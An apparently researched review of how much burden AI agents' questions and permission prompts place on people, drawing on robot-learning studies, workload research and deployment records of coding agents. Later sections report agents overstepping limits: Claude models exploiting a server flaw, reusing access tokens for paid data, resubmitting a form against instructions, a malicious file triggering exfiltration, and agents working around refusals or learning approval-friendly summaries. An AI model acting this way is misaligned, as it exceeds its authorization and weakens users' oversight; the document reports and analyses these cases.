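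The design weakens the comparison between asking and not asking. Everyone began with the version that never asked, and each version was always paired with the same concept, so practice or an easier concept could explain some of the improvement.

### How long each kind of question takes

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) first reports a study of the questions people ask when learning a task. Twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks, asked an experimenter about them and then tried the tasks themselves. They had to ask at least three questions per task, but averaged about ten. Of these questions, 82% were about a particular feature of the task, such as whether the way of gripping an object mattered, and 81% were yes/no questions.

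Another 18 people then taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked each person two questions about each skill. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Simon's question | Simon's time to ask | Person's time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? ("Can I pour cereal like this?") | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Can you demonstrate? ("Can you show me how to add salt from here?") | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
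| Does this feature matter? ("Can I pour at different heights?") | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

People took less than half as long to answer a question about a whole movement as one about a feature. But Simon has to perform the movement while the person watches, so the two kinds of question take about the same time overall. Five people needed the experimenter to repeat a question about a feature. Excluding those cases, people took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer such a question.

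Ten of the 18 people said the questions about whole movements were the easiest to answer, but the differences in this ranking weren't statistically significant. The ranking for smartness was much clearer, with 13 people choosing the questions about features as the smartest. One of them found such a question harder because it "actually made me think". So a robot designed to seem intelligent may ask questions that take more effort to answer.

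Cakmak and Thomaz scripted all six questions and always used the same kind of question for the same skill. The times they reported are a useful guide to what answering each kind of question requires, but the study didn't measure how much a robot would learn from the answers. A demonstration takes the longest, but it may also contain the most information.

### The order of the questions

Many active learners use uncertainty sampling, which means they always ask about whatever they are least sure of. One question may then have little to do with the next, so the person has to think about something new each time. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that this can slow people down and lead to more mistakes, so a robot that needs fewer answers doesn't necessarily make less work for its teacher.

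In one study, 26 people taught a NAO, a small humanoid robot. It chose its questions by uncertainty sampling, by a method that kept the person's workload low by considering how the questions followed on from one another, or by a hybrid of the two. The hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Racca's doctoral thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), adds that the way the robot chose its questions also affected people's error rates and response times.

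These errors reduce the value of asking. In the A-or-B example, a question is worth 4 if 90% of answers are right and only 2 if 80% are. An awkward sequence of questions could therefore require more effort from the person and be less valuable to the agent. Most selection rules don't account for how hard a question is to answer after the previous one. Bıyık and colleagues' participants found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, but the information gain rule also ignores order unless a designer adds its effect to the query cost.

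### The workload of different kinds of feedback

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The ratings measure how the work felt, which researchers can't learn by timing the task.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used the frustration question from this scale in an online study with 144 people, and separately asked them to rate mental effort from 1 to 9. Half the participants gave feedback on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captions for photographs. Everyone tried four kinds of feedback, with five questions for each, and then ranked the four kinds.

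| Kind of feedback | Spacecraft task | Caption task | Preference rank, spacecraft | Preference rank, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the landing | Type a caption | 1 | 3 |
| Categorizing | Give a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two landings | Choose the better of two captions | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing | Mark the parts of the photograph that best support a caption | 4 | 4 |

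Evaluating was the least popular in both tasks. People rated it the most frustrating and the most mentally demanding, and it took the longest. This feedback appeals to designers because it shows which part of a behaviour was good, but the study suggests that giving the extra detail takes people more time and effort.

Most reward learning uses preference queries in the sorting format. In the spacecraft task, people found sorting harder than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it took longer because they had two videos to watch. Comparisons therefore aren't always the easiest format. This is compatible with Christiano and colleagues' reason for choosing them over numerical scores, since a thumbs-up is simpler than a score.

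Demonstrations did well in the spacecraft task, but Cakmak and Thomaz's participants took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to answer a yes/no question about a movement. The equipment probably explains most of this difference. Flying a spacecraft with a few keys is like playing a game, while guiding a robot's arm through a movement is slow physical work. A designer therefore can't assume that a demonstration will take the same time and effort in one system as in another.

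Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly. While answering, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and a slower reaction was meant to show that the main task was taking up more of their attention. In the caption task, people reacted fastest when evaluating, the kind of feedback they had rated as the most demanding. The researchers suggest that people spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to watch the circle. A designer who relied on the reaction times would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which questions take the most effort from one who relied on the ratings.

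### Interrupting other work

The people who taught these robots had no other task, so the studies measured the burden of answering but not of being interrupted. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) studied interruptions in a simulated office. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails. Each person answered 12 emails without interruption, 12 while a "supervisor" asked about human resources every two minutes, and 12 while the supervisor asked about other subjects, such as hot dogs for the company party. The supervisor asked by either telephone or instant message, and people had to respond at once.

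The times in the table exclude time people spent dealing with the supervisor. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 20, are from a version of NASA-TLX with an extra question about stress.

| Measure | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors in emails | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
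| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

When the supervisor interrupted them, people worked faster without making more mistakes, but they rated themselves as more stressed and frustrated. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. A designer who based the query cost only on the time people spent on their own work would conclude that these interruptions had saved about two minutes, and would miss the added stress and frustration.

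Other experiments found that interruptions do slow people down. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes research by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University, who interrupted people during a seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal on the next step. This could fit with the email study if people lose time just after an interruption and then make it up by working faster, a possibility that Mark and colleagues raise.

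Conard and Marsh, in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found nearly the reverse of the email result. They gave a jigsaw puzzle to 110 undergraduates, and those who worked without interruption were 26% faster than those with one interruption and 30% faster than those with several. The researchers concluded that interruptions didn't affect stress, although people with several interruptions felt more stress than people with none. The tasks may explain the conflict, since a person can answer an email in fewer words but can't leave out pieces of a jigsaw. The small gap between one interruption and several also doesn't fit well with a fixed cost per question, under which several interruptions would add several times as much delay as one.

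Some of this probably carries over to AI agents that ask questions while people are busy with something else. The supervisor's questions were short and easy, like many of an agent's, and they still raised stress within about 20 minutes. Questions on the same subject as the emails were no less stressful than questions about hot dogs, so a relevant question isn't necessarily harmless. But the answers were of no use to the participants. Someone who has asked an agent to book a flight has a reason to want its questions, and may mind them less. The participants also couldn't postpone their answers, whereas an agent can often leave a question on the screen until the person is ready.

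People who were more open to new experiences finished the interrupted work faster, as did people with a greater need for order and routine, although the two traits together explained only 14% of the variation in completion time. Along with the split among Simon's teachers, this supports having an agent learn how much each person minds questions instead of using one query cost for everyone.

### Answering a language model's questions

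A person who doesn't answer questions may have to explain what they want in some other way, which also takes effort. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared answering questions with other ways of explaining preferences, using 388 people and GPT-4. Each person had five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a computer program should accept.

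Some people answered yes/no or open-ended questions from GPT-4, or judged examples it invented. Others wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. For the articles, two more groups labelled real articles, which the researchers picked either at random or to cover a wide range of topics. Each combination of subject and method had 20 to 30 people.

Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what the participant had told it. GPT-4's score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers also calculated how the score changed with each minute of the conversation, to reward methods that learned useful information early.

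GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or the labels did. People also reported that answering took no more mental effort, and in some cases less. Someone who says they like reading about tennis might mean professional matches or tips on improving their serve, and a question can find out which when the person wouldn't have thought to say.

This result means the query cost should measure how much more effort answering takes than what the person would otherwise do. If they would otherwise write a careful description, the difference could be zero or negative. If they would otherwise type a short request and get an acceptable result, all the effort of answering is extra. The experiment covers only the first case, because everyone had five minutes set aside to explain their views.

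Li and colleagues write the designer's goal as a weighted sum of the cost to the person and the gap between the person's judgments and the model's predictions. They suggest that the number of words a person types could stand for the cost. Their experiment gives every method the same five minutes, so they don't have to choose the weights. It can therefore show which method uses that time best, but not whether a sixth minute would be worthwhile.

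When people can stop answering whenever they like, the number of questions they answer doesn't show whether they stopped because they were satisfied or tired. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants may have stopped sooner with the trained assistant because they had said enough, or because its questions, which were longer in simulations, tired them. Ratings like those in NASA-TLX, collected when each person stopped, would help distinguish between these explanations.

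### Response time as a cost and a signal

The time a person takes to answer is a cost, but it is also informative, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes how an agent can use this information.

The method relies on a model from psychology in which a person choosing between A and B gathers evidence over time. Let *u* be the difference in reward between A and B. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed that depends on *u*, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold *a*, or B when it reaches −*a*. A cautious person has a higher threshold, and so decides more slowly but more consistently. The probability of choosing A and the expected decision time *t* are

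$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

If *u* is 0, the expected time is *a*². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward multiplied by 2*a*. The second adds what choices alone leave out. With *a* = 1, the model predicts:

| Difference in reward, *u* | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected decision time |
|---|---|---|
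| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

An agent that sees only choices would need many answers to tell a difference of 2 from a difference of 4, because the person almost always picks the better option in both cases. But the person decides roughly twice as fast when the difference is 4. To use both choices and decision times, the agent counts each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average choice by the average decision time. In this model, the ratio of the expected values of these averages is exactly *u*/*a*. If someone always picks A, with an average decision time of 0.5 for one pair and 0.25 for another, the agent estimates that the second preference is twice as strong.

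The agent's budget is also a fixed total amount of the person's time. Each question uses the time the person takes to decide, plus a constant for reading. If reading takes 0.5 units, a choice between two equally good options uses 1.5 units and a choice with a difference of 4 uses 0.75, so the agent could ask twice as many of the easier questions. Unlike a fixed query cost, the exact time a question takes is unknown until the person has answered.

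In simulations based on three real-world datasets, an agent that used both people's choices and their response times made fewer mistakes in finding the best option than one that used choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

The method could go wrong when people are slow to answer for reasons other than a weak preference. The five people who needed to hear one of Simon's questions again were all non-native English speakers. An agent that relied on response times would have mistaken their difficulty with the language for a weak preference. It would make the same error if someone looked away to answer the phone. The model also counts every second as equally burdensome, but the email study found that people can spend less time on their work and feel worse.

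### Helping without asking

An assistant may be able to learn what a person wants by watching. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, so the assistant can't consider them one by one. It can move, place or break a block, or do nothing, but it can't ask questions.

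AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which actions will earn a reward. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose its next action. The reward is +1 for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

The assistant reduced the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break by 21%, from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people, who also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. These participants rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained in a similar way to ordinary language models, and nearly as helpful as an expert human player.

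The assistant learned from actions that people would have taken anyway. When someone marked out the edge of a foundation, it dug out the rest. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant learned as much from that one action as it would have from asking how high the walls should be and getting an answer.

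Minecraft suits this approach because a misplaced block is easy to see and quick to remove. The assistant therefore has little reason to ask before acting, as in the version of the A-or-B example where a correction costs only 2. Building a house also takes many steps, and the assistant can learn something about the plan from each one. A traveller who asks an agent to book a flight gives it nothing to watch, and may not be able to reverse the booking.

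The study shows that an assistant can save people work without asking anything, but it didn't test whether asking would save more. One question about the height of the walls might have saved more effort than it took to answer, but no assistant in the experiment could ask it. Counting actions also leaves out the effort of monitoring the assistant. Someone who places fewer blocks but has to check every wall for mistakes may not feel that they are doing less work.

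### Small samples and short sessions

The robot studies with 18 to 26 teachers could detect only fairly large differences, so the timing of questions may still matter even though Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between Simon's three ways of asking. Their task was also so simple that any sensible set of questions might have been enough, and they suggest that a harder task could reveal a difference between the methods.

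Larger samples don't solve the problem of short sessions. Koppol and colleagues had 144 participants, but each answered only 20 questions, and Li and colleagues' participants spent five minutes with GPT-4. Neither study could show irritation that begins with the fiftieth question, or people getting used to an agent's questions and answering them more quickly. Mark and colleagues say they can't tell whether people would learn to cope with interruptions or become steadily more stressed. Novelty could also make questions seem more pleasant than they would be in daily use. Several of Simon's teachers said answering it was fun, but they might have felt differently after living with it for a month.

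Payment also changes how burdensome questions are. Mark and colleagues paid their participants 12 euros, and Li and colleagues paid about $12 an hour. A paid participant loses nothing by answering one more question before the session ends, while a person using an assistant at work gives up time they wanted for something else. Ratings from paid sessions are therefore better for comparing kinds of questions than for estimating how many questions people would tolerate from their own agent. Records from deployed systems, such as how often people approve a coding tool's requests, cover much longer use by people with their own work to finish.

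## What records of deployed agents show

Most available records come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The AI company Anthropic reports that people use its coding agent, Claude Code, for an average of 20 hours a week, far longer than a laboratory session.

### Permission prompts and preference queries

Permission prompts are requests to take an action, such as running a command or installing a package, while preference queries are questions about what the person wants, such as which of two designs to build. When Claude Code runs with manual approval, fixed rules trigger the permission prompts, and the language model decides when to make a preference query. The rules don't estimate the value of information, so a prompt can appear even when the person is almost certain to approve.

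One question can serve both purposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A permission prompt would have let the user refuse that command, and a preference query about which branches to delete would have established what the user meant before the agent chose a command.

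Both kinds of question also take the same person's attention. Someone who has just approved 30 harmless commands may read less carefully when asked about deleting branches, even though that question matters more.

### How approval habits develop

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks there were signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

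Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a higher approval rate for single actions, 97%. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so an answer about a plan changes what the agent does 13 times as often as an answer about a single action. It isn't necessarily worth 13 times as much, because a plan takes longer to read and stopping one command that deletes a database could matter more than correcting many plans.

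Many users have reduced the number of prompts themselves. As of June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

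These habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

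Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users answer fewer questions and make more corrections. But they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. New users' approvals partly reflect the default settings, which at the time required approval for each action. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start than people who gave up earlier.

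Watching an agent takes effort too, and it works only if the person notices the agent's mistakes. Anthropic warns that noticing them becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

### How often the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap grows with task complexity. Anthropic reports that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

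Anthropic also used Claude, the language model behind Claude Code, to classify the reasons for 500,000 stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

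Offering a choice and clarifying a request are preference queries, and together they account for 48% of the stops. Requests for approval account for far fewer, since the permission rules already produce most approval requests.

People interrupted the agent most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a question might not have prevented.

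These records show that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, as an agent guided by the value of information should. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the records don't show whether its questions were worthwhile. To find out, researchers would need to know how often an answer changed what the agent did and how much that improved the result.

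### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by limiting what the agent can do. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers without asking. It asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining prompts are more likely to matter, because each one concerns an action outside the limits.

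The benefit depends on setting the limits correctly. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make another Anthropic agent, Claude Cowork, send a user's files to an attacker's account. The files went through an Anthropic server that the agent had to reach in order to work, so the sandbox did not block them.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most user prompts with a second model that reviews risky actions. If this model blocks an action, Claude Code usually tries a safer approach. It prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an early test on 10,000 real actions, the reviewing model blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of a set of only 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model flagged the danger but misclassified the action as authorized by the user.

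Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

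Comparable numbers from other developers are scarce. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs of several products but gives a figure for the reduction in prompts only for Claude Code. It finds that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot also approve actions automatically inside a sandbox. Codex also has its own automatic review mode.

A person can also settle many prompts with one answer. Codex and the command-line version of Copilot let people approve one action or grant permission for a whole session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). People may then grant more than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash that limits every lasting permission, for example to a particular folder. The 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with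 ordinary prompts. A limited permission can therefore prevent later questions without giving the agent access to everything.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the prompts concern harmless actions, or that people approve without reading. If 3% of an agent's actions are unwanted, a careful person who rejects exactly those actions approves 97% of prompts. Someone who ignores the content and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the unwanted actions.

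There is evidence for both explanations. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so most individual mistakes could probably be undone. But in *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust.

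The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If nearly every prompt is harmless, people learn that reading prompts is rarely useful, and they are then less likely to notice a harmful one.

The best way to tell inattention from good judgment is to show people an action they should reject. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

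Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%. Part of that drop may be because the testers who got through many prompts were quicker and less careful from the beginning. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad approval. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

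The value of a prompt depends on these catch rates. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do 1,000 units of harm and the rest are harmless. On average, a prompt prevents 1 unit of harm if the person stops every harmful command, 0.17 if they stop 17%, and 0.05 if they stop 5%. With a query cost of 0.1 units, the prompts would be worthwhile early in the session but not after 50 prompts, even though the commands are just as dangerous.

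Catch rates can also be low because people read a prompt without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain enough; some involved both problems. For example, a request to run a short setup script can look routine whatever the script contains. Anthropic concluded that approving commands is not a suitable safeguard for people who don't write code, so it relies on stricter limits in Claude Cowork.

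Records of ordinary use could provide more evidence about whether people read prompts. If they do, they should spend longer on complicated commands and reject risky ones more often than safe ones. Researchers could also check how often people later undo an action they approved. It would also help to know whether attention carries over between tasks, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also examine the actions it proposes.

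### Making approval harder on purpose

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approving an agent's actions gradually makes people worse at judging them. The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. According to the paper, people who see a long series of routine requests from an agent switch from careful thought to rules of thumb and lose track of what the agent is doing.

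They also describe how the problem could spread to training. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work, a tired person's quick approval rewards the agent as much as a careful one. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. They don't present an experiment showing this in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose making some questions slower to answer, whereas most methods for reducing human burden try to make them quicker. The person would record their own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the software could prompt the person to say what would change their mind, or what assumption their approval depends on. Having to give reasons makes it harder to approve out of habit, and recording a view first keeps the agent's recommendation from influencing that view.

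In the A-or-B example, if stating reasons raised accuracy from 80% to 95%, the value of the question would rise from 2 to 5, which would justify up to 3 in added effort. For a routine command with little at stake, the same gain in accuracy might not justify even a few seconds. If the agent required reasons for every command, people would probably start typing the same phrase each time.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that some prompts should be removed. They suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, and using automatic checks for matters that don't require judgment. They also recommend giving people breaks and rotating them between tasks, which could help with the decline that Anthropic's testers showed.

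Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether people are still paying attention by tracking review times and rejection rates, and by planting known errors in the agent's work. Planted errors would use some of the attention they are meant to measure. The researchers also acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may prefer systems that don't make them think as hard. A design that improves people's decisions could therefore score badly on the ratings that studies often use to measure burden.

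*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways people oversee agents in scientific settings: checking the agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. All three take effort that a count of permission prompts would not include.

### Why people may still want to be asked

People can tire of approving an agent's actions and still not want it to act without them. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* describes a 2026 Okta survey in which only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine and less important decisions. For most uses, more than half were willing to delegate if they could approve or undo the action.

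Okta sells products that manage identities and permissions, so it benefits if companies believe customers want these controls. The survey also recorded only what people said they would accept, so it doesn't show how carefully they would read the hundredth request. Because the result combines approving actions with undoing them, it doesn't show how many people would be content without a prompt if they could easily reverse a mistake.

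Recent incidents give another reason not to judge an agent only by how rarely it interrupts people. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. One model got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run the calculations there. Another used access tokens from a local government's map to reach data that normally required a fee.

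In these cases, a person could have told the model to stop or find another source, but it carried on without asking. A third model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it was relying on another confirmation page that it had only assumed would appear.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and the incidents don't show how often Claude Code does this for customers. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a milder version of the problem, in which agents did more than people had asked while staying within their permissions. After a refusal, agents typically look for another way to reach the same goal, which is useful if the person objected only to one command, but not if they objected to the goal. In auto mode, the agent continues after a block, which saves the person a question but depends on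 the reviewer distinguishing between these two kinds of objection.

Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Training that rewards finished tasks and gives no credit for stopping to ask can have the same effect as a very high query cost *c*, even if the developer never chose a value for it.

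## Turning human burden into a number

A developer who chooses a query cost has to decide what the cost should depend on and how many units of reward a minute of a person's time is worth. Researchers have proposed several formulas for the cost but done much less to find out what a minute is worth.

### Six cost functions

The simplest formula uses the same cost, *c*, for every question. Bıyık and colleagues vary the cost with the question, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR's cost to penalize long messages. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) assigns a higher cost to a question if the robot has recently asked another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each person who answers questions a separate cost. *Learning and Reasoning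 about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) uses a cost that depends on what the person is probably doing.

| Cost depends on | Formula | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | *c* | Number of questions | Length, difficulty, timing, growing irritation |
| The question | ε − *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> | Whether the options differ mainly in one feature | Answering time, timing, earlier questions |
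| Words in each message | 0 up to the budget *B*, then (*w* − *B*)/*B* | Long questions and long replies | Number of short questions, difficulty, timing |
| Time since the last question | *C*<sub>max</sub> − (*C*<sub>max</sub> − *C*<sub>min</sub>) × Δ*t*/*T*, then *C*<sub>min</sub> after time *T* | Questions in quick succession | Difficulty, total number, the person's other work |
| The person answering | *f*<sub>*m*</sub> for person *m* | Differences between people | Changes in one person's burden |
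| The person's situation | Average over the situations they may be in | Busy and quiet moments | Effort of answering, earlier questions |

The cost that depends on the question is ε − (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>), where *d*<sub>1</sub> is the largest difference between the two options in any feature and *d*<sub>2</sub> is the next largest. If two drives differ by 0.9 in speed and 0.2 in distance from other cars, the cost is ε − 0.7. If they differ by 0.8 in distance instead of 0.2, the cost is ε − 0.1.

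In REVOIR, *w* is the number of words in a message, and the user sets one budget for reading and another for writing. With a reading budget of 100 words and a writing budget of 50, a 40-word question with a 10-word reply has a cost of 0, while a 130-word question has a cost of 0.3. Ten short questions in a row also have a cost of 0, so REVOIR keeps asking them as long as their expected benefit is positive.

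### A cost that falls after each question

Ghose and colleagues' robot prepares a meal with a person, who takes turns with it and gives only a vague preference, such as wanting something healthy. After each step, a language model lists the dishes the person might be making and estimates how likely each one is. The robot asks a question if

$$H > C(t)\,\log n$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the dish, *n* is the number of plausible dishes, and *C*(*t*) is the cost in the table. *H* can't exceed log *n*, so the cost is a threshold on the robot's uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. Suppose *C*(*t*) starts at 1 after a question and falls to 0.5 over ten steps. With two plausible dishes, a robot that is 70% sure of one would ask again after three steps, and a robot that is 90% sure would never ask.

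The robot then picks the question with the largest expected information gain. But the size of that gain doesn't affect its decision to ask, so it may interrupt the person even if none of its questions would help much. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

In 967 simulated sessions, with recipes that averaged about 23 steps, the robot asked 1.9 questions on average. Asking reduced its mistakes from 4.9 to 4.1 per session, and a larger language model reduced them to 3.1. The methods that Ghose and colleagues compared it with made more than 11. But they didn't compare the falling cost with a constant one, so the results don't show whether having the cost fall helped. They tried the robot with real people only three times, and left people's reactions to its questions for future work.

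The shape of this cost may not suit everyone. A person who has stopped work to answer one question might rather answer a related one right away than be interrupted again in ten minutes. The cost also resets completely, so a robot that asks every ten steps all day incurs only the minimum each time.

### Choosing whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues study a bandit in which the agent never sees its rewards. At each step, it either chooses an arm or asks one of several teachers to compare two items. Each teacher has a query cost and a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Teachers answer at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the better item when β is very high.

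A less accurate teacher is sometimes more useful. In one example, a system recommends conferences to a student, and the best choice depends on whether papers about applications are worth 8 or 6. Papers about benchmarks are worth 5. An expert would choose applications over benchmarks in both cases, so the expert's answer wouldn't help the system decide. A teacher with β = 0.5 would choose applications 82% of the time if they are worth 8 and 62% of the time if they are worth 6, so the system could tell the two cases apart after enough answers.

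Their method, active teacher selection, uses tree search to plan when to ask a question and which teacher to ask. On 20 versions of the conference problem, it earned more than agents that gathered information for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better when it could choose the teacher than when it got one at random. When the researchers raised all the teachers' costs, it asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

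Separate costs also determine who answers. If a designer bases them on wages, the agent will tend to ask lower-paid people more questions. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of people's accuracy could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely, and that differences in cost could reinforce existing inequalities.

### The exchange-rate problem

A query cost is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. In the A-or-B example, an agent with *c* = 8 doesn't ask, because a true answer is worth only 6. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves *c* alone, the answer is worth 60 and the agent asks, although nothing about the person or the task has changed.

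Money can link the two scales. Suppose a question takes one minute from a person who values their time at $30 an hour, so it costs them $0.50. If booking the wrong flight would cost them $100, the 20-point difference between a right and a wrong action is worth $100, so one point is worth $5. The $0.50 then equals 0.1 points, and the agent should ask. If the mistake would cost only $1, one point is worth $0.05, so the same $0.50 equals 10 points and the agent shouldn't ask.

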